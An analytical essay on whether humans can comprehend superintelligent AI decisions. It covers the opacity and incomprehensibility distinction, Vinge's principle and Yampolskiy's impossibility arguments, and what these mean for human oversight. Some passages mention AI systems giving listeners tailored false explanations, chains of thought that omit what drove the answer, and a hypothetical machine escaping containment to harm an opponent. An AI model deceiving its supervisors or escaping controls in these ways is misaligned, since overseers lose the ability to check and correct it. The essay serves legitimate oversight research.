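# Can humans comprehend what superintelligent systems do, and what follows for oversight?

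## What does it mean to comprehend what a machine does?

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive work, from mathematics to business strategy. AI safety researchers ask whether people could supervise such a system, and the answer depends largely on whether people could comprehend what it does.

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The definition fixes a date because people perform better with better tools. Without one, the standard would keep rising, and in the extreme people could match any superintelligence by first building one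 and then asking it. A weaker definition is enough to raise the problem of supervision, though, since the supervisors are usually individuals or small teams.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave a common reason for expecting machines to far exceed human ability. Human thought, even in groups and with technology, depends on brains with tight limits on cell count, memory and signalling speed. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. This argument is about capability and doesn't show that people would be unable to follow the results. Accountants, for example, understand a pocket calculator's sums even though it works much faster than they do.

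Oversight is the ability of people to check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it through two activities, monitoring and intervening, and adds that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have the control to carry it out. Oversight therefore requires some comprehension, though it is harder to say how much, and of what.

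### Written programs and trained networks

A programmer writes the rules in an ordinary program. If one line sounds an alarm whenever a cable carries more than 90 percent of its rated load, a colleague can find that line and say what it is for.

Nobody writes the rules of a neural network, the kind of system behind nearly all current AI. Engineers choose only the layout, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The weights start out random. A training procedure then repeatedly runs the network on examples or in a simulator, scores the output, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. The result is a long list of numbers that does the job. Even small networks have many weights. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in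 *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a small network to run a simulated power grid, and it has 65,536 weights between its two hidden layers of 256 units each. Large language models have many billions of weights.

The developer can inspect every weight in the model. Genewein and colleagues write that our knowledge of its full code is perhaps AI's most distinctive feature. But a full list of weights explains a model's behaviour about as poorly as a full list of molecular positions explains how an engine works. Interpretability research tries to explain that behaviour from the model's internal computation. With language models, a supervisor can also read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, although this text may leave out what determined the answer.

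### Four things to comprehend

For a supervisor, comprehending what a machine does can mean understanding the action (what the system did or proposes to do), its consequences, the reasons the system chose it over the alternatives, or the mechanism (the computation that produced it).

Suppose one transmission line in a city's power grid is close to its thermal limit on a hot evening, and an AI system recommends moving two connections inside a substation from one busbar to another. A busbar is a metal bar where lines meet, and changing which lines share one changes the paths that current can take through the city. The engineer on shift has a few minutes to accept or refuse.

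She comprehends the action completely, because she knows the substation and can find the switches on her diagram. Understanding the consequences takes more work, but she can run the proposal through a simulator and watch the load on the hot line fall as neighbouring lines pick up the difference. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes how control-room engineers already work this way, using forecasts, simulations and their own experience. A congested line can set off a cascade of failures that ends in a blackout. She is less able to grasp how the new layout will behave tomorrow if the wind drops and a second line trips.

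The engineer may understand what a switch would do without knowing the system's reasons for choosing it. Dmitruka and Freivalds's simulated grid has only 14 substations, yet its controller has 219 actions to choose from. The engineer may think of a good argument for the switch herself, which would give her a reason to accept it, but the system may have proposed it for a different reason. A machine's "reasons" here can mean just the features of the situation on which its choice depended, described at a level where a person could weigh them. She could also print out the system's weights and still not understand the mechanism that produced the choice.

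A readable copy of a network can recommend much the same actions for different reasons. Dmitruka and Freivalds collected the network's choices in stressed states of the grid, where at least one line carried more than 85 percent of its limit, and fitted a decision tree to them, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests with 100 endpoints. The tree picked the network's first choice in 78.3 percent of test cases and one of its top three in 99.9 percent. But when they measured which inputs each controller relied on, they found that the network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree depended mainly on which element sat on which busbar. An engineer who studies the tree would therefore be wrong to attribute its reasons to the network. The measurement deserves some caution, since methods of this kind can mislead when inputs are correlated, and loading and layout probably are.

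Reading the rules also isn't enough to predict their consequences. The decision tree did better than the network it copied, keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulated episodes, compared with 37 for the network. In one scenario it also briefly loaded a power line to more than 120 percent of its limit. An engineer could hardly have foreseen that from the flow chart alone.

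Some tools are designed to show consequences. Leyli-abadi and colleagues discuss GridOptions, one of the first AI decision aids to reach a real control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead, offers operators several plans for relieving congestion, and lists the advantages and disadvantages of each. The operators choose a plan and carry it out. They can choose sensibly without knowing how the optimiser found the plans, as long as the listed disadvantages are accurate and fairly complete.

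### What if things had been different?

People are poor judges of their own understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, and are often badly wrong. The philosopher Henk de Regt concludes that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. We therefore need to check understanding with a test that a person can fail.

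Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* begins with the difference between knowing that the coffee spilled and understanding why it spilled. One old answer, with roots in Aristotle, is that we come to understand why by learning the cause. But a person can learn a cause and still be missing something. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, retold in the encyclopedia, a person hears from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows the cause, but she will keep asking questions until she has some grasp of how the moon's pull moves the water.

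Catherine Elgin and de Regt take the missing part to be an ability. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before, and can anticipate which other parts a change in one part will affect. Grimm describes a map of dependencies whose parts move. To grasp it, someone must be able to vary one part and foresee what happens to the rest, including what stays the same. We can therefore test whether someone comprehends a thing by asking her questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Some of the questions must be new to her, since she could have memorised the answers to old ones. She should also be able to notice when her account has gone wrong.

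The test applies separately to each of the four objects. The engineer has some grasp of the system's reasons if she can say what it would have proposed had the hot line been at 70 percent, or had a neighbouring line been out for repairs. She grasps the consequences if she can say where the current would have gone. To grasp the mechanism, a researcher would have to predict how the output changes when someone deletes a group of units.

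The test requires only that people who understand something can cope with changed conditions. Some philosophers don't think this sort of ability distinguishes understanding from ordinary knowledge. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved "especially unspecial", and Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge also requires tracking changes in the world. But they are arguing over whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, and neither denies that people who understand have this ability.

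Strevens (2024) adds that to understand something, a person must grasp a correct explanation of it, not just have one, and that she grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. Suppose the grid system's explanation is that it avoids "brittle" layouts. If the engineer can't recognise a brittle layout when she sees one, she doesn't understand the proposal, even if the explanation is true.

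### Who is asked, with what help and in how much time

On Strevens's account, grasp comes in degrees, and people can try to grade it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever approves an AI system's deployment should show that she can reason from the evidence to the claim that the system is safe, explain the case in her own words, predict how it would change if the facts did, challenge it, and revise it. For each element, she records whether she grasps it fully, partially, not at all, or only in its role, meaning that she knows what it contributes but not how it works. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the scheme on two worked scenarios and found that they could devise tests of these abilities. They haven't yet run the tests on decision-makers, so it isn't known how well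 the grades track real understanding.

Comprehension also depends on who is doing the comprehending. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, illustrate this with a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel but can't learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering can. An alien with vast knowledge of the field understands them at once and finds nothing new. Their formal definition makes the dependence explicit: a system's output is learnable for a given observer if studying more of its past output lowers that observer's expected error in predicting later output. (Prediction is a thinner thing than comprehension. One can learn to predict a colleague's decisions without any idea why she makes them.)

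Memory also limits comprehension. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone working through ever harder Wikipedia articles. She can understand each article but not the whole collection, because past a certain point she forgets the early ones. Once she has forgotten the definition of a derivative, for example, she can no longer follow the article on the chain rule.

The same variations apply to the grid engineer. Alone, with five minutes, she can't say why the system chose that substation. With a week and a simulator that lets her change the inputs and see how the recommendation changes, she might work out much of the reason. A research group with a year might find the mechanism, and the field would then understand something that the engineer still doesn't. Barrett and colleagues expect understanding to be divided among many people and their documents wherever the stakes are high and the argument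 is long.

Calling something "incomprehensible" is imprecise unless we specify to whom, with what aids and in how much time. A thing is incomprehensible in practice if people can't grasp it with the aids and time they have. It is incomprehensible in principle if they could never grasp it, with any aids and any amount of time. The second claim is far stronger because it covers every teacher, notation and instrument that anyone might ever invent, so we can't establish it by showing that many engineers have failed to understand something. What is incomprehensible in practice can become comprehensible as textbooks and tools improve.

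"Any aid" needs a limit, for much the same reason that Genewein and colleagues needed their 2010 limit. If an assistant understands the proposal on the engineer's behalf and tells her to accept it, she hasn't comprehended it herself. The aid counts if she can answer the what-if questions herself afterwards.

Although either kind of incomprehensibility could lead to the same blackout, the distinction matters a great deal for what to do next, because better tools and longer deadlines can help only with the practical kind.

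### Approval without comprehension

Suppose the engineer has accepted two hundred proposals, all of them fine, and accepts the next one without looking. If she would have accepted it even if it were dangerous, her approval is no evidence that the proposal is safe, and it protects nobody. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns of this situation, in which the overseer becomes "a superficial actor in a system they cannot meaningfully penetrate". Gaube and colleagues see a further harm in badly designed oversight, an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing damage but lack the means to do so. Actual utilities may be close to this. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert's view that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read ...", although that sounds at least partly like a problem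 of missing records, which is different from reasoning that nobody could follow.

Yet an approval can mean something without full comprehension. If the engineer refuses whenever her simulator shows an overload, her decision does depend on the proposal, whatever she makes of the system's reasons. And people rely every day on things they don't understand. Patients take medicines whose chemistry is a closed book to them, and few passengers could explain a jet engine. The philosopher Myles Burnyeat held that telling someone a thing can pass on knowledge in a way that it can't pass on understanding, and on that view most of what anyone gets from experts is knowledge without much understanding. (Grimm thinks this overstated. If you ask why I am late and I answer "traffic", you understand at once, because you already know what traffic does.)

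Barrett and colleagues try to distinguish justified from careless reliance on other people's work. In what they call warranted deference, a decision-maker admits that she can't reconstruct part of a safety case, shows that she understands that part's role, and gives her reasons for trusting the people who produced it. She also keeps a list of what she doesn't understand and marks whether her decision depends on each item. An engineer who can't explain her simulator's numerical method has a harmless gap if only the simulator's results matter and others have tested them. If she can't say when the simulator is unreliable, she probably shouldn't approve anything based on it.

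This account sensibly describes how people trust surgeons and bridge designers, but it depends on somebody understanding the work. Other surgeons can follow a surgeon's reasoning and object to it, and a patient's trust in her is partly trust in them. There might be nobody, or only other machines, able to check a superintelligence's reasoning in this way, and people would then need other grounds for deferring to it.

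## How does incomprehensibility differ from opacity?

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why nobody might be able to check a superintelligence's reasoning, which it calls opacity and incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque when people can't access it because they lack the tools to interpret it, an engineering problem that research may solve. It is incomprehensible when people have full access to it and still can't follow it, because it exceeds what human minds can do.

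Rost's example of opacity without incomprehensibility is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It is a simple statistical model, and the only reason people can't inspect it is that its developer claims it as a trade secret. But the problem still isn't easy to fix. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS in 2016, it couldn't compel disclosure and settled for warning judges about the tool's opacity and limits.

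Rost contrasts a superintelligence with a judge who writes a 200-page opinion. The opinion is difficult, but a diligent enough reader can follow it because reader and judge have the same kind of mind. Human minds are often opaque to one another too, however, as the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out. A reader can weigh the judge's written reasons but can't observe what happened in her brain, and she may have decided first and found the arguments later. Similarly, a machine's mechanism might be incomprehensible to us while its reasons are only hard to access, so whether we can understand its mechanism and whether we can understand its reasons are separate questions.

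### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. As *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises them, an owner may conceal how a system works, a user may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the system's mathematics, which handles a great many variables at once, may not match "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

When opacity comes from secrecy or lack of expertise, somebody else understands the system, and the remedy is disclosure or training. The mismatch of scale is harder to classify. *Data over dialogue* takes it to mean that nobody can explain the system's reasoning in terms humans can understand, which is what Rost calls incomprehensibility. Burrell's own wording is weaker, because a good summary might bridge a mismatch of scale.

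*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that large models are opaque in practice because even experts can't go through all the weights and connections, and developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before a full review is finished. The paper adds that machine learning will often be opaque in principle too, because the systems form their own models of the patterns in their data. That reason seems too weak to support the conclusion, because people have learned to understand things nobody designed, such as the tides.

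The philosopher Paul Humphreys came closer to incomprehensibility in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know everything about it that is epistemically relevant, which roughly means everything that bears on whether to believe the result. A process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know all of this. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, explains that ordinary opacity depends on what she knows now and may disappear as she learns. Essential opacity depends on her fixed capacities, so some of it will remain however much she learns.

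Humphreys's evidence for essential opacity is practical, though "essential" suggests a limit in principle. He wrote that most simulations are so fast and complex that no person or group can "in practice reproduce or understand the processes". Scientists simulate many systems step by step because nobody has an exact formula for how they behave. If mathematicians found one, Humphreys said, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Human nature would not have changed, so the opacity can't have come from human nature alone. Essential opacity is probably best described as a property of a particular procedure, and people can sometimes avoid it by finding another way to reach the same answer.

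### Granting everything in turn

A thought experiment helps to separate the cases. Suppose that supervisors receive four things, one after another:

1. Access to the code, the weights, the training data and all records.
2. Honesty, meaning that the system and its makers answer every question as truthfully as they can.
3. The best tools that anyone could build for examining the system.
4. Unlimited time, with as much paper as they like.

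Something is opaque if it becomes clear with access, honesty or tools. It is incomprehensible in practice if it becomes clear only with unlimited time, and incomprehensible in principle if it stays unclear even then. The supervisors should be the people best placed to understand the system, because otherwise a lack of training will look like a limit of the human mind. As before, they must answer the what-if questions themselves.

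A bank's secret credit-scoring formula multiplies a dozen facts about each applicant by fixed numbers and adds up the results, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 600. Access would explain almost everything about a refusal, because anyone with a calculator could then work out what would have changed it. The applicant may still wonder why a late payment lowers her score by 40 points and not 20. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports a distinction by Søgaard that applies here, between why a network gives a certain output for a certain input and why training gave its parameters the values they have. Access includes the training data to help answer the second question.

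Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a neural network that looks at a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant and answers yes or no. Anyone with access to the network would find a list of weights, which explains very little. Making the network honest may not help either, since a network of this kind can't describe its own workings. Understanding it then depends on tools for analyzing it, and until someone has tried them, nobody knows whether the network is opaque or incomprehensible. People often call such a network a black box, a term that mostly describes the state of research on it rather than the network itself.

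An explanation can be easy to understand but false. For example, a bank's chatbot might tell a rejected loan applicant that her income was too low, when the bank actually rejected her because of her postcode. She would understand the explanation and not know that anything was missing, but she would be wrong about what would have got her the loan. Even a chatbot that never lies could be mistaken about the reason. Yampolskiy cites experiments in which split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, made up explanations for what they had just done. A machine might also honestly give a reason that had nothing to do with its choice, and then only tools for examining the machine would expose the error.

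A false account can also replace one the listener couldn't follow. Parents tell small children that the stork brings babies because the children wouldn't understand the true story. Yampolskiy warns that advanced systems could likewise give adults false explanations fitted to each listener's abilities. A supervisor therefore can't tell from a clear explanation whether the reasoning behind it is transparent, opaque or incomprehensible.

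Suppose a computer simulates every molecule in a glass of water, with public code and nothing hidden. With unlimited time, a person could repeat each step by hand. But the physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Humphreys quotes, said she would have only "a mountain of computer tape", with no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. A new concept would help her more than extra time would. Such concepts may exist even when nobody can work out the details without going through every step. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some processes nobody can predict step by step are predictable at a coarser level of description.

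If a process has no coarser description, a person can answer a what-if question about it only by rerunning the whole calculation. A reader's comment on *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, asks whether we could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all its computations on paper. Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. We could do this, given an absurd amount of time, but we would be doing its processor's job. LessWrong's entry *strong uncontainability* sets this aside as a trivial sense of understanding. The what-if test should therefore count only answers that come from some grasp of the process, not from a complete rerun.

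**Some concepts may be impossible for any person to acquire.** The same LessWrong entry describes someone from the 10th century who has full access to the blueprint of an air conditioner. She still wouldn't expect the machine to cool a house, because she doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. She could learn both from a patient teacher, but no teacher could explain them to a chimpanzee. If a concept were as far beyond people as refrigeration is beyond a chimpanzee, it would stay hidden even after all four grants. Nobody can give an example, because any concept that a writer could explain wouldn't qualify. The comparison therefore illustrates incomprehensibility in principle but doesn't establish whether people ever face it.

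If a tool makes a piece of reasoning clear to supervisors, they learn that it was only opaque. But they can't tell from a tool's failure whether the reasoning is opaque or incomprehensible, because they never have the best possible tools or unlimited time.

### Sure of the win, unsure of the moves

People often confuse incomprehensibility with unpredictability. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge encountered the problem of predicting greater minds when he tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence, and his editor told him that no one could write that story. Arbital generalizes this as Vinge's Principle, under which less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones when perfect play isn't possible. For example, anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves.

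Yet Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and that it probably would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, explained in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. He can't predict Kasparov's moves, and in any given position he would guess the same move whether Kasparov or an ordinary grandmaster was playing. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his prediction of who will win. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict any of the turns but is confident that they will reach the airport.

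Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more precise with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On every turn, a spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. She makes the same prediction for each player's next move, but she expects Deep Blue to win far more often. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength she missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

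Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* turns Vinge's idea into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof overlooks that someone could match the machine's decisions by running a copy of it, which takes no great intelligence. Arbital's version of the principle avoids this problem by applying only to people without machine aid. The principle also fails in noughts and crosses, because people already play perfectly and nothing can outplay them. Even where the proof works, it shows only that people can't foresee every decision, and Yampolskiy accepts that they may still predict much better than chance.

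The proof also doesn't show that people couldn't understand a decision afterwards. Yampolskiy himself says that unpredictability is related to incomprehensibility but isn't the same thing, and his other paper illustrates the difference. A chess program makes a queen sacrifice that nobody predicted, then shows that it forces checkmate in twelve, so a competent player can now understand the move fully. RandomBlue is even simpler to understand, since it chooses its moves at random, but understanding it doesn't help anyone predict the next one. A spectator can also be sure that a chess program will win without ever understanding how it did.

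This kind of confidence matters for oversight because it might let people rely on a system whose steps they can't follow. But Yudkowsky's passenger can have it only if he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. If he isn't sure that his friend means to take him to the airport, his friend's skill is no reason to expect to arrive there, and he can't tell from an unfamiliar turn whether they are on the way. A superintelligence is competent by definition, but people may be unsure of its goal.

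Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, which goes further than his proof. An engineer can physically block a dangerous switch setting without predicting which of the remaining settings a controller will choose. But her guarantee depends on a complete list of what the controller can affect. In a far-fetched example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, such a list fails when a machine that plays noughts and crosses turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

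### Could a translator abolish the difference?

Rost's distinction assumes that some reasoning would remain incomprehensible to people whatever tools they had. If engineers could build a translator that put any machine's reasoning into human terms, all the reasoning that had seemed incomprehensible would turn out to have been only opaque. Rost concedes this, and agrees that one of his main objections to the political legitimacy of a governing superintelligence would then hold only until the technology improved.

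He nevertheless expects incomprehensibility to be the normal case. He argues that if a system governs better than people because it thinks in ways they can't, restricting it to reasoning they can follow would remove that advantage. But finding an answer is usually much harder than following the reasoning for it. The chess program may find its queen sacrifice through a search that no person could carry out, while the twelve moves that justify it are easy to play through. A system could therefore keep its advantage in searching and still give reasons that people understand, but only where a short justification exists. Nobody knows how often one would exist for a superintelligence's decisions.

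The translator would also have to be faithful, which is hard because it must leave things out. A complete copy of the network would be accurate but useless as an explanation. Suppose Yampolskiy's mortgage network simply adds up the contributions of a hundred factors and approves the loan if the total is above zero. Income contributes +3 and savings +2. Each of the other 98 factors contributes −0.06, or −5.88 in all, so the total is −0.88 and the bank refuses the loan. A translation that mentioned only income and savings, the two largest factors, would lead anyone to expect approval.

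The translator might do better by looking for what the 98 small facts have in common. Perhaps nearly all of them are signs of unstable employment. A translation with three factors would then be short and close to the truth. But if they have nothing in common that a person could recognise, there may be no translation that is both short and faithful. Much of the dispute over incomprehensibility is about which of these situations is typical of very capable systems.

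Yampolskiy calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible. By that standard, even a mechanic can't explain an engine, because her explanation leaves out the behavior of its molecules. A more useful standard would require an explanation to give the right answers to the what-if questions supervisors need to ask, and to include the limits of its reliability.

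A translation that matches the system's outputs may still misdescribe how the system works. Researchers can extract counterfactuals from a model, which are claims about what it would do in other circumstances. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Emily Sullivan treats whether these counterfactuals capture how the model actually works as a separate question. For example, the decision tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds fitted to their power-grid controller usually agreed with the network, but for different reasons. Supervisors can't detect such a difference by reading the translation, so they have to change the inputs and see whether the system responds as the translation predicts.

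A translation must also show why the reasons support the decision. "The applicant scores high on factor 31" is an English sentence, but "factor 31" is only a label to supervisors until they can see how it relates to repaying a loan, just as "brittle" is only a label to the grid engineer.

Even a perfect translation could be too long to understand. Engineers can in principle convert any network into an enormous decision tree made only of "if" statements, which Yampolskiy describes as human-readable but "not human-understandable". A person could understand each line but couldn't hold the whole tree in mind. A perfect translation would make the system comprehensible in principle, but a grid engineer with five minutes to read a million pages of it would be no better off.

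## Do logic and computation prove that some machine decisions are beyond us?

Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of a superintelligence have no faithful translation short enough for people to read, however long they search for one. He claims two impossibility results. The first is that some decisions are unexplainable in his strict sense, which requires complete accuracy. The second, which he calls incomprehensibility, is that no human could completely understand any 100 percent accurate explanation of certain decisions. He accepts that neither result applies to a program for noughts and crosses, and has in mind a superintelligence acting in new and unrestricted domains.

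### Explanation as compression

His most mathematical argument treats an explanation as a compressed file.

1. A system's code and its input together determine each decision, so one long string of bits can encode everything behind it.
2. An explanation is useful only if it is shorter than that string, and accurate only if it keeps all the information relevant to the decision.
3. An explanation that meets both demands is therefore a lossless compression, like a zip file.
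4. Some strings have no lossless compression.

Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation that is both useful and accurate.

The fourth premise is a theorem that can be proved by counting. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 bits. Shortening one by more than 10 bits leaves 9 bits or fewer, and only 1,023 strings are that short, counting the empty one. Each short string can stand for at most one original, since otherwise nobody would know which original to restore. So no method can shorten more than 1,023 of the 20-bit strings by that much, which is just under one in 1,024. The same argument works for strings of any length, so fewer than one string in a billion can be shortened by more than 30 bits. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives the general count, which is 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs of at most k bits.

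Yet zipping files works in practice, because people don't pick them at random from all possible strings. Trained models aren't random picks either, since training fits them to regularities in the data. Li (2026) points out in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that no learning algorithm could exist in a world of incompressible noise. Some of what a large model stores is probably close to arbitrary, such as phone numbers and traces of the random starting weights. But an engineer doesn't need those details to understand why a grid controller proposes moving two connections.

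Compressibility is also a poor measure of comprehensibility. A Go program that learns only by playing against itself has a very short complete description, consisting of the rules of Go, the training program and the random seed that set the starting weights. Anyone with enough computers could use it to rebuild the network exactly, provided the hardware rounded numbers the same way each time. The description is an enormous lossless compression of the network, but it doesn't explain any of the network's moves. Yampolskiy himself quotes a warning from Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, measures how much information the thing contains but not how hard it is to understand.

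### Does an explanation have to lose nothing?

Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. This is nearly a matter of definition, because a much shorter program that agreed with the model on every input would itself be a program for the model, so the model would be that simple too.

A mortgage network that looks at a hundred yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible applicants, about 10³⁰, and an explanation that gets just one of them wrong counts as imperfect. The theorem doesn't establish how many errors there will be or where. A single error can matter a great deal, for instance if it concerns the evening when the controller blacks out the city, or if an attacker can search for it. Supervisors then need to know about that exception, which is still much less than knowing everything. An explanation can also cover fewer cases. Rao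 shows that the best short explanation of how a model behaves near one case is at least as accurate there as the best explanation of the same length for all cases.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more ambitious theorem. They conclude that four things can't hold together: the task is complex, the AI is good at it, the explanation is short enough for people to interpret, and it is completely faithful. By a completely faithful explanation they mean a text from which a fixed program can compute the probability of every output the AI might give. Let |e| be its length in bits, Q(y|x) the probability the AI gives to the right answer y on input x, and C(y|x) the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic term, the theorem is

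|e| − log₂ Q(y|x) ≥ C(y|x).

Anyone who has the explanation can work out the AI's probabilities, and then needs only about −log₂ Q(y|x) more bits to pick out the right answer y, because a good code gives likely answers short codewords. The explanation and those extra bits together make a program for y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program for y.

The inequality demands surprisingly little, though. One way to produce an answer is to write it out, so C(y|x) never exceeds the length of the answer by more than a constant. The theorem therefore never forces the explanation of an output to be much longer than the output. A mortgage decision takes one bit, and a choice among the grid controller's 219 actions takes eight. For decisions like these the theorem rules out nothing. (Suzuki and Wang add that one could count the network's internal states as part of the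 output. The bound may then grow, but so does the amount the explanation has to cover.)

They also grant that there would be no problem if a short program did the AI's job. Their claim that none will is only a hypothesis, based on the fact that computers wrote text badly until large language models arrived. Their advice, which is sensible even without the theorem, is to explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application and to design governance on the assumption that explanations are incomplete.

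In practice people run out of time first. Someone who read one weight a second, day and night, would need about 31,700 years to read a trillion. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading at the normal speed of 238 words a minute, without sleep, would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with a billion weights, small for 2026, has 16 billion bits, so reading it would take four years. The reader would remember almost none of it, since the record for memorising the digits of pi is 70,000, which is at most 233,000 bits. People therefore can't in practice understand the weights by reading them, but they don't have to if a coarser description is enough.

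### Proofs too long to write down

Yampolskiy also says that an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. Proofs can be arbitrarily long, he argues, so some explanations would be too long for anyone to survey. In any fixed system of arithmetic, some short theorems do have only enormous proofs, but how long a proof has to be depends on the system.

Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger logic shortens the proofs of some theorems by more than any computable amount chosen in advance. This result is now called the speed-up theorem. The philosopher George Boolos published an example in 1987, in "A Curious Inference". It has five axioms, and three of them define a function f that grows very fast. f(1,x) is 2 times x, f(2,x) is 2 to the power x, and f(3,x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. So f(3,4) is 65,536, and f(4,4) is a tower of 65,536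 twos. The other two axioms state that the number 1 has a certain property, and that if a number has it, so does the next number. The conclusion is that f(5,5) has the property.

Anyone can see that this follows. But first-order logic can generalise about numbers and not about properties of numbers, so a first-order proof has to work up from 1, one number at a time. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), the shortest such proof takes on the order of f(5,5) steps, too many for anyone to write down in this universe. Mathematicians usually shorten a proof by establishing a lemma once and reusing it, but the lemma needed here is about properties in general, which second-order logic can express and first-order logic can't. Boolos considered the numbers that belong to every collection that contains 1 and, whenever it contains a number, also contains the next. He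 showed that applying f to these numbers always gives another of them, and the proof is short.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave the problem to automated theorem provers. The programs found a short proof, including the lemmas, once people had supplied the concepts by writing suitable shorthand notations by hand. With a superintelligence, the machine would presumably supply the concepts, and an argument that is hopelessly long in human concepts might take only a page in the machine's. Whether people could always learn those concepts depends on the human mind and can't be settled by logic.

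Yampolskiy's second argument from proofs uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He maps each decision to a conjecture about the natural numbers and each explanation to a proof. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the mapping needn't preserve what the decisions are about, which greatly weakens the argument. Lunch orders could be mapped to conjectures in the same way, but that wouldn't show that some lunch orders are inexplicable. Incompleteness also limits the machine. If a statement has no proof in the system the machine works in, the machine has no proof of it either and must have decided on some other ground.

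### Bigger minds and smaller ones

Yampolskiy proposes measuring an algorithm by the minimum intelligence needed to understand it. He notes that students heading for the mathematical sciences average 163 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, while future historians average 148. He then predicts a barrier at any concept that would take an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ ranks people against one another. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, and in a normal distribution about one person in 10²³ would reach it. The lack of such scores therefore reflects how the scale is built and doesn't show that any concept is beyond us. Similarly, the GRE averages describe the people who apply to each field, not the minimum ability someone would need to learn it with a good teacher and ten years. Yampolskiy also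 grants that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it.

Yampolskiy also draws on the theory of formal languages, suggesting that people are to a superintelligence as a weaker automaton is to a stronger one. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can't check whether brackets match when they can be nested to any depth, because it would have to keep an unlimited count of the open ones. A machine that can also store notes in a stack can do this, and stronger machines can recognize patterns that the stack machine can't. But a person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any computation that a computer can, so the two are in the same class. Yampolskiy concedes that the gap is one that holds "in practice", like the gap between remembering a trillion items and remembering seven.

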